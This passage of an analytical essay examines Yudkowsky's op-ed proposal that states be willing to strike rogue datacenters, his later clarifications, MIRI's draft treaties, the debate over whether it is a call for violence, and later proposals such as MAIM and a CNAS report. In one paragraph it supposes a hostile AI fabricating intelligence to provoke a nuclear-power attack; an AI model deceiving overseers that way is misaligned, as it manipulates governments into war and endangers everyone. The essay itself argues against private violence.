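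The movement's defenders can fairly reply that it had tried to keep Kirchner out. Elmore told Goldman that she had expelled him and his co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, from PauseAI because they wanted to break the law in acts of civil disobedience. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025. Tan mentions the episode in a short paragraph that doesn't name Kirchner, though it supports his argument better than the airstrike sentence does. Like the firebombing, the episode has no known connection with the op-ed.

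### What terrorism researchers conclude

Mauro Lubrano, who lectures at the University of Bath and wrote *Stop the Machines*, a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that people easily conflate groups that want to destroy technology violently with groups that want a pause or regulation. He thought it wrong to blame violence on the existence of groups like PauseAI. Doug McAdam, a sociologist at Stanford University, was speaking about movements in general when he told Duffy that it is "not unusual" for one to produce a radical flank.

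Researchers who study terrorism have long separated radical opinions from radical acts, because very few people go from one to the other. Fear of extinction is an unusual grievance because the harm lies entirely in the future. It leads to violence only if a person finds the threat credible and also believes that lawful ways of stopping it have failed. Undistorted warnings about AI can lead someone to the first belief, as can the public statements of AI companies, but he has to add the conclusion that it is now up to him to stop the threat.

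"A Eulogy for Man" contains something very like that second belief. The choice to build AI, Moreno-Gama wrote, "has already been made for us", so the only question was whether to "lay back and allow this thing to unfold". Here he disagrees with the op-ed, which is bleak but is still an appeal to governments, and so makes sense only if governments might still listen.

On this account, treating AI safety as extremism could make attacks more likely. Research on anti-nuclear movements found that governments that talked to their opponents early and made some regulatory concessions avoided the worst escalation, while those that dismissed or repressed them met more radical opposition. Tan blamed politicians for giving the idea of extinction by AI any hearings. Platformer, by contrast, criticized OpenAI for lobbying against AI laws in California and the European Union while Altman was urging people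 to trust the democratic process.

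## What Yudkowsky later said he meant

Yudkowsky has never withdrawn the airstrike sentence. He explained it on Twitter within days of the op-ed, returned to the policy in his 2025 book with Nate Soares, and defended his wording again in April 2026, after the firebombing at Altman's home. Each time he wanted states to be ready to destroy a forbidden data center, even in a nuclear-armed country that had never joined the agreement. In 2023 he called the idea extraordinary and expected nobody to adopt it, but by 2026 he was calling it obvious and sensible.

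### Law, treaty and force

On 30 March 2023, the day after the op-ed appeared, Yudkowsky answered people who had accused him of calling for violence. He said George Orwell had noticed that totalitarian governments describe mass graves in vague euphemisms so that the public will support a brutal policy without seeing the harm it does. He also cited the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who thought it undignified for citizens who carry no gun to feel morally superior to the police and soldiers who protect them. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who proposes a law should admit that people who defy it go to jail, and that somebody shoots them if they try to escape. He said a treaty that works may mean sanctions that starve families, or a war.

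On this account, Yudkowsky mentioned the airstrike because it was one of the harms the treaty could cause. He said his frankness would help honest opponents argue that the harms outweighed the benefits, and he was angry that some people had condemned him for being frank. He has a point, since a writer who proposed the same moratorium without mentioning enforcement would have drawn less criticism but told readers less. But the op-ed included only the most frightening harm, and he first mentioned the starving families on Twitter.

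His second point was about the word "violence". He accepted that his treaty might need guns and airstrikes behind it, but he distinguished lawful from unlawful force and said that people ordinarily use "violence" for the unlawful kind. Someone who opposes violence doesn't usually mean to rule out punching a mugger or collecting taxes. He didn't claim that lawful force is always right or that unlawful force is always wrong. He wrote that one could make a case for John Brown, the abolitionist who raided a federal armory in 1859. He also thought that zoning rules that block new housing were wrong, but he wouldn't endorse shooting a city council member who enforced them. If the gunman then complained that the council had been violent, he thought, the gunman would be misusing the word.

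Yudkowsky added that describing a treaty as violence might "encourage actual terrorism". Solana soon had the same fear about Yudkowsky's own predictions.

One passage in the post is awkward for his defenders. Daniel Eth had stressed that the op-ed asked governments to adopt a policy in advance and didn't call for any strike now. But Yudkowsky wrote that threatening such things and never having to do them is "not very morally distinct" from doing them. He said this view put him closer to Heinlein than to Orwell, who would have cared more about how many people actually died, though he granted that Orwell had a point too. If Yudkowsky is right, asking governments only to "be willing to" strike makes deaths less likely but does little to excuse the proposal.

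### Nuclear retaliation

The next day he responded to the claim that he wanted nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He said he had meant that the alliance should destroy the data center with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. The "risk of nuclear exchange" was the risk that the owner would carry out that threat. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first, and saw no reason to give it up in order to add a taboo against "first use of GPU farms".

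Yudkowsky used Russia as his example. If Britain, the United States and China came to believe that a large training run could kill their entire populations, he argued, they would not let Russia build a GPU cluster, even if they knew for certain that Russia would retaliate with nuclear weapons. He saw a danger that Russia might wrongly expect them to back down, so he said they should announce their position well in advance. He blamed both world wars on a lack of this kind of clarity. He added that the advice would hold even if the allies were wrong about AI, because Russia would still need to know what they believed and how they would act.

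His denial is convincing, but in his example he accepted the certainty of a nuclear exchange, whereas in the op-ed he had accepted only "some risk" of one. When a strike is certain to start a nuclear war, it saves lives on average only if the chance of extinction is greater than the fraction of humanity the war would kill. Critics were right that he would accept a nuclear war to stop a training run.

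He also argued that if he had meant nuclear first use, he would have said so "very clearly", because it's dangerous to be vague about such things. He is right about the danger, but this also counts against the op-ed, which didn't specify who would start the nuclear exchange.

### What he conceded

In a further note, Yudkowsky agreed with critics that most international agreements, including those on nuclear weapons, bind only the countries that sign them. He called it "extraordinary" for an alliance to declare that it will strike a country outside the agreement. He insisted on it anyway because a plan that required every country to volunteer would be impossible. He argued that the other countries could still decide not to die if Russia refused to join.

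Yudkowsky cited the precedent of Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak, the Iraqi reactor that had also come up on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that without the raid, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons by the time it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

Like the airstrike in Yudkowsky's sentence, Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor targeted a building that had not yet produced anything dangerous, because of a prediction about what its owner would do with it. But Iraq, unlike the country in his sentence, had signed the relevant treaty. Israel also acted alone, and the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. Yudkowsky's proposal requires the great powers to agree on the strike beforehand. Some historians also think the raid drove Saddam Hussein to start a larger, secret weapons program. A similar response to a strike on a data center would defeat its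 purpose.

Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt the policy. He wrote that he had spent twenty years trying to make sure there were other options, and that he expected everyone to die. He said the op-ed set out what survival would take, in case many people one day decided they wanted to survive.

### The book and the draft treaties

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and proposed much the same policy. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, Yudkowsky and Soares want an international authority to monitor every cluster larger than eight of the best chips of 2024, under treaties "backed by the threat of bombing data centers". The reviewer thought this draconian but understandable given what the two men believe. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* is harsher and calls the plan's chance of starting a "global thermonuclear war" "huge". Yudkowsky and Soares's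 answer to the nuclear objection was that data centers "can kill more people than nuclear weapons", which is also how the op-ed ranked the two dangers.

On the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that leaders who expect their own children to die will sincerely help to enforce a treaty. The site also has *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which warns that its authors aren't experts in international law. Its enforcement article, Article XII ("Protective Actions"), lets members act against any state, whether or not it has joined, if there is credible evidence that it is trying to build superintelligence. The article doesn't use the word "airstrike", but the options it lists include cyberattacks, seizing chips and "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware".

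Article XII covers most of what the op-ed left out. Except in emergencies, members must first try measures such as trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. If they attack, they must limit harm to civilians where practical, explain publicly what they are targeting and why, and stop once the threat is gone. They may not annex territory or use the attack to change a government.

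In other ways the article is broader than the airstrike sentence. Yudkowsky named only data centers as targets, while the draft also allows members to disable "specific facilities or assets directly enabling AI development", which could include a chip factory or a research laboratory. The op-ed's trigger was the construction of a GPU cluster, to which the draft adds forbidden research. A single member may act alone, and the treaty's council reviews the attack afterward. The draft's minimum size for the clusters it covers is low, at just over 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

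The draft bases all this on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which recognizes a country's right to defend itself. That is a weak basis, because Article 51 is about responding to an armed attack, and a country that builds a data center hasn't attacked anyone. The members also promise not to treat one another's Protective Actions as aggression. That would reassure China if the United States bombed a data center in a country that hadn't joined, but the promise wouldn't bind the country that was bombed.

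Two months after the book came out, four researchers at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a longer version of the book's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Its article on enforcement is almost word for word the same as the book's. The main difference is who judges an attack. In the book's draft, a council of fifteen countries can find against an attacker by majority vote. In MIRI's version, the council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could probably block a finding against itself.

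The body of the institute's paper mentions diplomacy and sanctions, then says countries could "escalate to other means at their disposal", without saying that these include bombing. More than thirty pages later, in the notes to Article XII, Scher and colleagues write that "narrowly targeted airstrikes" should be available as a last resort, once all diplomacy has failed. They explain that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit, but they chose to be explicit because deterrence works better when everyone knows what will happen, and because rules against misuse have to describe what they regulate. Yudkowsky is not one of the paper's authors, but he had given the first of these reasons in 2023.

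Their precedents for Article XII differ from his. They leave out Osirak and cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it had obstructed UN weapons inspectors. These examples all involve governments that were already under some international obligation, Iran as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and Iraq under the terms that followed the 1991 Gulf War. For a state outside an agreement, their best example is North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006, and was sanctioned. They admit that the sanctions didn't stop it, so the part of the policy that Yudkowsky called extraordinary still has no good precedent.

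Abecassis, one of the paper's authors, has described the agreement as a "defensive military coalition" and compared it with alliances that former enemies formed against a common threat. That is more candid than "Protective Actions". MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published a month after the attack on Altman's home, returned to softer language and refers to "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations". It also argues, as the op-ed did not, that states that grasp the danger may attack one another's AI projects with or without a treaty, and that a treaty with inspections and a way to settle disputes gives them something to try first.

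### The April 2026 essay

Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* the same month as the firebombing. In most of it, he argues that attacks by individuals are wrong and would not stop AI, but he also gives his fullest explanation of the airstrike sentence.

Yudkowsky opened with the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, and explained why he no longer took only the libertarian lesson from it. He wrote that in a well-run country, state force comes from a few known sources whose rules people can learn, so people who pay their taxes know that nobody will shoot them over taxes. He added that such force can still be unjust, as when a peasant must hand over two thirds of the harvest, but that the peasant at least knows how to avoid worse treatment.

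In 2023 Yudkowsky mostly appealed to how people use the word "violence". In his new essay, he explains why they might use it that way. He also argues that an alliance that intends to bomb forbidden data centers must bluntly tell everyone beforehand, because people can't avoid force they don't know about.

He gave three reasons for mentioning the airstrike. Some treaties exist only on paper, and he wanted readers to know that the one he proposed would be real. If he had left enforcement out, the same critics would have said he didn't realize that somebody might have to enforce his "pretty treaty". And other countries needed to know that the treaty's members feared superintelligence more than they feared using military force. As examples of warnings that were too soft, he cited theories that Hitler misread polite British messages about Poland in 1939 and that Saddam Hussein misread American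 ones before invading Kuwait.

The third reason is a good one for a foreign minister, but no government was going to learn its neighbors' intentions from an opinion piece in TIME. The first two reasons are more relevant to the op-ed, and the second was a good prediction, because critics could easily have attacked a treaty with no means of enforcement.

His new example was North Korea, which he said had around 50 nuclear bombs. In the example, North Korea steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He wrote that diplomats should tell North Korea that it is terrifying the United States and China, and that the two countries will destroy the data center with conventional weapons unless North Korea shuts it down. If North Korea refuses, they should carry out the threat. He doubted that it would then use its nuclear bombs, since that "wouldn't end well for them", but he didn't think the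 possibility should stop the strike.

Yudkowsky applies the same principle to North Korea as he had to Russia, but the case is much easier. Russia has thousands of warheads, and in 2023 he stipulated that it would certainly use some, whereas North Korea has far fewer and, in his telling, probably wouldn't use any. Diplomacy also comes first this time. A reader who learned of the policy from the North Korean example would think it far less dangerous than one who learned of it from the Russian example, although Yudkowsky never said that Russia was now exempt. The Spectator's reviewer had already mocked the idea that China would let the United States attack North Korea over AI research, but in the essay China is also frightened and takes part in the threat.

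The table shows how the wording changed. All six texts cover countries outside the agreement.

| Text | Date | Words for the strike | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Op-ed | March 2023 | "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" | Nothing specified |
| Twitter posts | Spring 2023 | "preemptively destroy that datacenter"; "airstrike a GPU farm" | A clear warning |
| Book's draft treaty | 2025 | "military actions to disable or destroy AI hardware" | Sanctions, visa bans, an appeal to the Security Council |
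| Scher and colleagues, notes | November 2025 | "narrowly targeted airstrikes" | The same steps, and all other diplomacy |
| *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* | April 2026 | "destroyed by conventional weapons" | Diplomacy |
| MIRI's summary | May 2026 | "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" | Sanctions and asset restrictions |

By 2026, Yudkowsky's mood had changed more than his policy. In 2023 he had stressed that conventional treaties and diplomacy would not be enough, but in 2026 he cited the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, pointing out that the world had greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a global tyranny. He also sounded amazed that politicians were listening. He had told the people behind a proposed national ban on new data centers that superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from abroad, and they later added limits on chip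 exports.

The nuclear precedent is only partly encouraging. A note to the book's draft treaty acknowledges that India, Pakistan and Israel got nuclear weapons without ever joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that North Korea got them after leaving it. The world has survived these four failures, but on Yudkowsky's premise it would not survive even one failure of an AI treaty. This is why his policy has to include airstrikes, and why it remains as extraordinary as he once said it was.

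### "Bombing datacenters"

In the essay, Yudkowsky accuses some accelerationists of lying about him. He says they quote him as calling for "b*mbing datacenters" (the asterisk is his), "two words I did not utter". He also objects to a second invented quote about "nuking datacenters", saying there would be no reason to use a nuclear weapon when a conventional missile would do.

He is right that neither phrase is in the op-ed, and anyone who attributed them to him in quotation marks made up the quote. But Futurism's headline and Solana's title were paraphrases, and Futurism had no stake in the dispute. Transformer's reviewer, who found the policy understandable, also wrote of "bombing data centers". An airstrike on a building is a bombing in ordinary English, and Yudkowsky himself had appealed to the ordinary meaning of "violence". He would have had little reason to complain about a headline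 saying that he wanted governments to bomb data centers that break a worldwide ban.

Yudkowsky also said that TIME had given him one day to write the op-ed so that it would still be topical. He didn't offer this as an excuse, since he had thought he was wording the airstrike line "quite carefully". In 2026 he still believed the line was clear even out of context, as long as people quoted it accurately. He wrote that it should be obvious he meant states protecting a ban that had worked until then, not "some guy with a truck bomb".

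The phrase "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" rules out an individual with a truck bomb, since an airstrike requires an air force. But someone who reads only that phrase wouldn't learn that there is a ban, let alone one that had worked until then.

Opponents can keep distorting a clear sentence, so Yudkowsky's three years of explaining the airstrike line don't prove that it was unclear. Sympathetic readers who misread him on their own are better evidence, but most of them misunderstood the sentence about nuclear risk, not the airstrike line. His warning to North Korea is harder to misread than either sentence because it states who is making the threat, what they want shut down, and which weapons they will use if diplomacy fails. He had three years to arrive at that wording, compared with one day for the airstrike line.

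## Whether proposing airstrikes by states is a call for violence

Yudkowsky wanted governments to be ready to bomb data centers, where people work, so in the plainest sense he called for violence under certain conditions. His accusers usually mean something worse, either that he encouraged private citizens to commit violence or that anyone who shares his forecast ought to. Those charges are much harder to support, though some of the usual defenses of the op-ed are also weak.

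### Force at the end of every law

A few days after the firebombing at Altman's home, the podcast host Liron Shapira offered to debate anyone who thought people worried about extinction by AI had called for violence. John Alioto, an AI engineer who has worked at Microsoft and Google, accepted. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira gave about a 50 percent chance that AI will have put the world on an irreversible path to ruin by 2050, and Alioto complained that he couldn't derive the number. But both men condemned the attack, and Alioto said neither Shapira nor Yudkowsky was to blame for it.

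Shapira described the op-ed's policy as a tree of possibilities. On the branch he considered most realistic, all the major AI powers sign the treaty, nobody dares build a forbidden data center, and everything stays peaceful. On another branch, somebody builds one and refuses to stop, and an airstrike destroys it. He thought it misleading to name the whole tree after that branch, because every seriously enforced law has one like it. He argued that people who support armed guards at the Hoover Dam haven't called for violence if a guard shoots a man planting a bomb there.

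This is roughly true of domestic law, where the police will eventually enforce even a parking fine if the driver keeps resisting. It is less true of treaties. A reader of titotal's 2023 post on nuclear brinkmanship pointed out that most treaties are not backed by armed force, and that a country that breaks one is more likely to face sanctions, or see the other members stop complying too, than to face a military response.

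Shapira's own example shows this. He imagined every country but one agreeing to stop emitting CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and imposing sanctions on the holdout. Members of the real CFC treaty, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, similarly restrict trade in the chemicals with countries that haven't joined, though by now every country has.

Shapira answered that Yudkowsky was guarding against a treaty with a penalty of, say, a billion dollars a year, which a country hoping to get rich from superintelligence would happily pay. Alioto found that reasonable. CFCs also had affordable substitutes, and superintelligence might not. But these points are specific to AI. Yudkowsky included airstrikes because he thinks a single violation could kill everyone, so he has to defend them on that ground and can't just point out that all laws are backed by force.

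### Alioto's two replies

Shapira asked Alioto whether the op-ed would still have been a call for violence if Yudkowsky had asked governments to "exercise sufficient enforcement" against a rogue data center. Alioto first replied that it would not, and that he would have agreed with the op-ed, though he would have understood the phrase to include military intervention. By this standard, a policy that allows airstrikes is a call for violence only if its author mentions them.

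Alioto's reason was that the original sentence "contains violence". He applied this test consistently for a while, accepting that a policy of shooting saboteurs to guard a dam is also violent rhetoric, though justified. But if the term covers justified policies, applying it to the op-ed isn't much of a criticism. Alioto therefore also needed to claim that violent wording does harm even when it is conditional and lawful.

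He thought readers could misinterpret it and that some had. He also said it was odd for Shapira to foresee a path from today's AI to the end of the world but none from proposing airstrikes in TIME to violence in the street. The comparison is effective in a debate, but the two forecasts need separate evidence, and nothing known about the suspect's writings connects him to the op-ed. The harm to Yudkowsky's cause is much better documented than a link to violence. Alioto told Shapira that people who use violent rhetoric "silence" their own voices, and for three years Yudkowsky's opponents had quoted one clause of the op-ed and ignored the rest.

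Alioto recommended following the astronomer Carl Sagan, who campaigned against nuclear weapons, rather than the Weather Underground, which bombed the US Capitol in 1971 to protest the war in Indochina. The Weather Underground is not a very good comparison for Yudkowsky. It planted the bomb itself, while Yudkowsky wants governments to agree to limit a dangerous technology, as Sagan did.

He also thought that Yudkowsky should have discussed airstrikes only in private meetings with presidents, since no treaty existed yet. But every law has to be proposed before it is passed. If nobody may mention enforcement until a treaty exists, the public will have to judge the treaty without knowing what enforcing it might involve.

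Alioto's second reply was stronger. He said Shapira kept defending a milder policy than the one in Yudkowsky's TIME op-ed, which has no exception for allies, civilians or countries that hadn't signed the treaty. If France stayed out of the treaty and filled a building in Paris with GPUs, Alioto said, under the op-ed's policy the treaty's members would still bomb it, even though it might be used for streaming video games. He exaggerated a little, since Yudkowsky was writing about the large clusters on which companies train the most powerful AI. Alioto also said a single government could decide alone to strike. The op-ed doesn't specify who decides, but the draft treaty that accompanied Yudkowsky's 2025 book does allow a single member to act alone.

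Shapira "somewhat" agreed that it would be lawless by international standards if only the United States and China signed the treaty and then bombed data centers in France or Russia, and said one could even call it excessively violent. He had been imagining a treaty that nearly the whole world had voted for. Yudkowsky's policy doesn't depend on such a vote, and an example he defends from 2023 is very close to the case Shapira conceded. In it, Britain, the United States and China refuse to let Russia build a GPU cluster, even at the risk of nuclear retaliation.

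### Countries that never signed

A treaty creates no obligations for a country that hasn't consented to it. This rule is one of the oldest in international law, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties includes it. An alliance therefore doesn't have the authority over outside countries that a police officer has over everyone in a city, including people who voted against the law.

The UN Charter forbids countries from using force against one another except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. Many lawyers think self-defense also covers an attack that is about to happen. The usual test comes from the American secretary of state Daniel Webster, who wrote in the 1840s that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming" and leave no time for deliberation. A war against a threat that might develop later is a preventive war,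 which most lawyers consider illegal.

The airstrike in the op-ed is preventive by this standard, because it would be launched in response to the building of a data center. The first training run may be months away at that point, and the country may never intend to train anything dangerous. Israel's raid on the Osirak reactor was also preventive, and the Security Council condemned it.

Yudkowsky's defenders could reply that Webster's test makes no sense for this danger. A country can see an army massing at its border, but if Yudkowsky is right, nobody will see a superintelligence coming in time to stop it. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it resembles the American and British governments' case for invading Iraq in 2003. They argued that waiting for proof of Iraq's weapons would be too dangerous, and the weapons turned out not to exist. The airstrike sentence begins "If intelligence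 says", so any government acting on it would have to trust the same kind of agencies that were wrong about Iraq.

The one lawful way to use force against a country outside the treaty is through the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind all UN members whether or not they agree. In 2004, for example, the council ordered every country to keep weapons of mass destruction out of terrorists' hands. If it banned large GPU clusters in the same way and authorized force against violators, an airstrike would look much more like policing.

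But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto such a decision. The council could authorize a strike on North Korea, Yudkowsky's example in 2026, if none of the five vetoed it. Russia could block a strike on its own territory, his example in 2023, and France could block one on Alioto's data center in Paris.

Yudkowsky defended himself by saying that people ordinarily use "violence" to mean unlawful force, which doesn't include a treaty backed by airstrikes. But an airstrike on a non-signatory country without the council's approval would almost certainly be unlawful, so it would be violence by his account of the word. He could answer that existing law is inadequate to the danger, and he has said that unlawful force isn't always wrong. He would then be defending the strike as a justified exception to the law, which is harder than defending it as law enforcement.

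"Preventive war" is a fair description of what Yudkowsky proposed. Calling it that is a serious criticism, but quite different from an accusation of terrorism. Governments have openly argued for preventive wars, and their opponents have called those wars illegal or reckless without treating everyone who worried about the same threat as an extremist.

### The case against brinkmanship

titotal's post is a good example of how to reject the policy without misdescribing it. titotal called the idea "really, really, really bad" but didn't condemn Yudkowsky for it, since it might make sense for someone who is nearly certain that AI will kill everyone. The post was for the many readers who thought extinction much less likely.

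titotal doubted that a nuclear power would obey an ultimatum, and also argued that obeying would be a mistake. A government that gave in once would invite another demand and show other countries that the method worked. More threats of bombing would follow, and each could start a war. A government might reasonably conclude that holding out was safer.

titotal's next argument was about the kind of world in which the policy could exist. If most countries feared AI enough to risk nuclear war over it, they could also spend trillions on alignment research, or cut off a defiant country's internet access and its supply of chips. In such a world, extinction would be less likely than it is now, and risking a war to prevent it would be harder to justify. Yudkowsky would probably answer that money can't rush the research, and that a single forbidden cluster would be as deadly as ever until somebody finished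 it. This is a real disagreement about alignment, and neither man's view of violence affects it.

The risk from one cluster also matters more than the overall risk that people usually quote. Shapira's 50 percent covers everything anyone might build before 2050. If 20 large training runs shared that risk equally, each would have about a 3.4 percent chance of killing everyone. A strike with a 10 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that would kill a third of humanity would kill 3.3 percent of people on average. Counting only people now alive, even someone who accepted Shapira's forecast would have almost no reason to prefer the strike. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how someone could share much of Yudkowsky's fear and still reject his policy.

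titotal had a moral objection as well. Suppose Uganda tried to build an AI to cure a disease that was killing its people. Countries whose treaty it had never signed would order it to stop and then bomb it if it refused. titotal thought this would be wrong even if they tried to compensate Uganda in some other way.

The last argument in the post accepts Yudkowsky's premise of an AI that wants to kill everyone. Such an AI might welcome a rule under which nuclear powers threaten one another over data centers. It could use fake evidence to convince the alliance that Russia had a hidden cluster, much as bad intelligence convinced people that Iraq had hidden weapons, and so provoke an attack. The scenario is speculative, but people who take Yudkowsky's own scenarios seriously can't dismiss it for that reason.

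### From belief to private violence

Some critics argue, without relying on the airstrike sentence, that anyone who really expects AI to kill everyone must approve of attacks on the people building it. Shapira attributed a version of this argument to the writer Sarah Haider, who he thought was arguing in good faith. By his account, she said that if she believed the danger was so high, she would call for violence or at least condone it, and that people who do believe this should admit as much. The title of Alexander Campbell's essay on the firebombing hints at the same argument.

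Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. AI will very probably kill everyone unless somebody stops its development.
2. It is right to use violence if that is the only way to save everyone.
3. Attacking an AI company, or a person who works for one, would help to stop AI.
4. No lawful method would work as well.

Together they imply that private violence is justified. The first premise alone implies nothing of the kind.

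Alioto's reaction to Haider's argument shows how easily the word "violence" can lead people to overlook the argument's missing steps. When Shapira first presented it, Alioto called it "absolutely valid", apparently thinking of airstrikes under a treaty. Shapira then explained that the argument's supporters had in mind attacks like the one on Altman's home, and Alioto said, "I categorically reject it."

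The usual reply is to deny the third premise. A firebomb in San Francisco wouldn't stop the other American labs or the Chinese ones. The research group Epoch AI estimates that American models are only months ahead of Chinese ones, so even destroying every lab in the United States would give the world little extra time. Violence would also make a treaty harder to get, because governments could use it to discredit the campaigners, suppress protest and justify treating AI as a matter for the security services. Research by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan suggests that nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones, though they studied attempts to overthrow a government or win independence, which are not much like campaigns for a treaty.

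This reply also explains how Yudkowsky can support an airstrike and oppose a firebomb. In his plan, the airstrike comes after nearly everyone else has stopped, so it would stop the last holdout. Without a moratorium in force, bombing a data center would be as futile as attacking Altman. Even by Yudkowsky's reasoning, the strike is useful only under that condition, which headline writers cut from his sentence.

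But the futility reply is about results. Someone who rejects murder only because it wouldn't work will accept it once it seems likely to work, as it might if one company got years ahead of all its rivals and governments refused to intervene. Tan made this complaint when he called Yudkowsky's restraint "strategic, not moral". The complaint is unfair to Yudkowsky, who has also said that such attacks are wrong, but it is a sound warning about the futility reply.

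A better answer denies the second premise, at least for private individuals. Yudkowsky can't do this by saying it is always wrong to kill innocent people, because the airstrike he proposed might kill a technician on the night shift. He needs a reason why states may sometimes do what individuals may not.

One reason to reject private violence is that people who feel certain of a catastrophe are often wrong. If certainty justified killing, it would also justify killings by abortion clinic bombers and by anyone Andreessen had persuaded that delaying AI is murder. Everyone is safer under a rule that forbids individuals to kill on their own judgment, even when an attack would succeed, and people who think AI is deadly have as much reason to want that rule as anyone else.

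Another reason is that a state can give warning, while an attacker who comes to someone's house at night gives no warning and no chance to avoid the attack. In Yudkowsky's plan, the alliance announces what it will destroy and why, and the threatened country can save the data center and everyone in it by shutting it down.

Yudkowsky's case against private violence relies on the difference between lawful and lawless force, but the strike he proposes on a non-signatory country would be unlawful. He can still argue that it would be public, collective and avoidable, which is enough to distinguish it from the firebombing. His opponents can continue to call it an illegal war.

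People who believe in a terrible danger have rarely reached the conclusion this argument implies. Alioto's hero, Carl Sagan, warned that a nuclear war could cause a global winter and might even end the human race, but nobody thought this obliged him to approve of bombing missile factories.

### Other people's airstrikes

Others have written about bombing data centers since Yudkowsky did. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published "Superintelligence Strategy" with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They compared the rivalry over AI to nuclear deterrence and named it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Just as nuclear powers don't attack each other because they expect to be destroyed in return, a state under MAIM doesn't make a bid for AI dominance because it expects its rivals to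 sabotage the project before it succeeds. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to "kinetic strikes on datacenters", which means bombing them.

"Superintelligence Strategy" presented Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects, partly as a description of the position the great powers were already in. MAIM is less restrictive than the proposal in Yudkowsky's op-ed in that it includes no ban. Yudkowsky's alliance would close its own large clusters first and strike only after somebody defied the ban. Under MAIM, each state goes on developing AI and decides for itself when a rival has gone too far.

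There is little sign that opponents of AI safety called Schmidt or Wang violent for this. Tan quoted a spokesperson for Hendrycks's center in his article about the firebombing, but he relied on Yudkowsky for airstrikes. Hendrycks would have been a more useful example for him, because a second prominent AI safety advocate who had written about strikes on data centers would have helped show that Yudkowsky was not alone in raising the idea.

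Security specialists now discuss such attacks in the ordinary terms of their field. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), published by the think tank RAND, started from the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. In Root's model, the United States and China would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so both do. A commentary in The Dispatch (2025) described a policy debate with military preemption at one end and an AGI "Manhattan Project" at the other, and called for humility from both sides.

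The proposal that attracted the most attention came from Jacob Stokes, whom newspapers called a former Obama official. He had advised the vice president on Asia policy, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Jacob Stokes Bio* (2024). The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published his report, *Superpowers and AGI*, on 27 August 2026, and he spoke about it at an online event a week later.

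The report's summary is much tamer than the headlines it produced and doesn't mention strikes. One of its nine recommendations is a rehearsal in which officials would work out when and how to keep China from getting AGI. In the body of the report, Stokes considered what that could involve. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes his observation that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions". Stokes also warned that this would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war, a warning that the French site Developpez.com put at the top of *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. Iran had already bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States.

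Stokes's reason for a strike was nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's. He worried that China would get AGI before the United States did, and CNAS also lists preparing to steal the technology among his recommendations. The objection that the op-ed would punish a country for ignoring a treaty it never signed applies more strongly to Stokes's proposal, because there would be no agreement or worldwide ban for China to violate.

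Many people objected harshly. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, said that striking data centers because of how China might use them would be "the height of recklessness" and could start a war between nuclear powers. WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), whose title means "crazy proposal", reports his criticism and adds that Chinese state media had equated the idea with terrorism. A more measured Chinese commentary, which 华侨网 republished as *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), says that threats of military strikes violate the basic norms of international relations, but notes that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government.

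Hu Xijin, the former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, responded that if the United States attacked Chinese data centers, China would fire missiles at the American mainland and wouldn't confine its retaliation to Asia, according to the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網's *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*. Hu doesn't speak for the government, but his threat is the kind of response titotal had predicted from a nuclear power given an ultimatum.

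Some headlines left out the proposal's conditions, as headlines about Yudkowsky's had. According to WinFuture's headline, the United States "should" bomb the data centers. Collins (2026) turned a suggestion to study an option into a command with the title *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, and joked about "blowing up your rivals". Futurism did better than it had in 2023. Wilkins mocked Stokes's "brilliant idea", but the headline includes the word "consider" and makes clear that the military would carry out the strikes to stop China.

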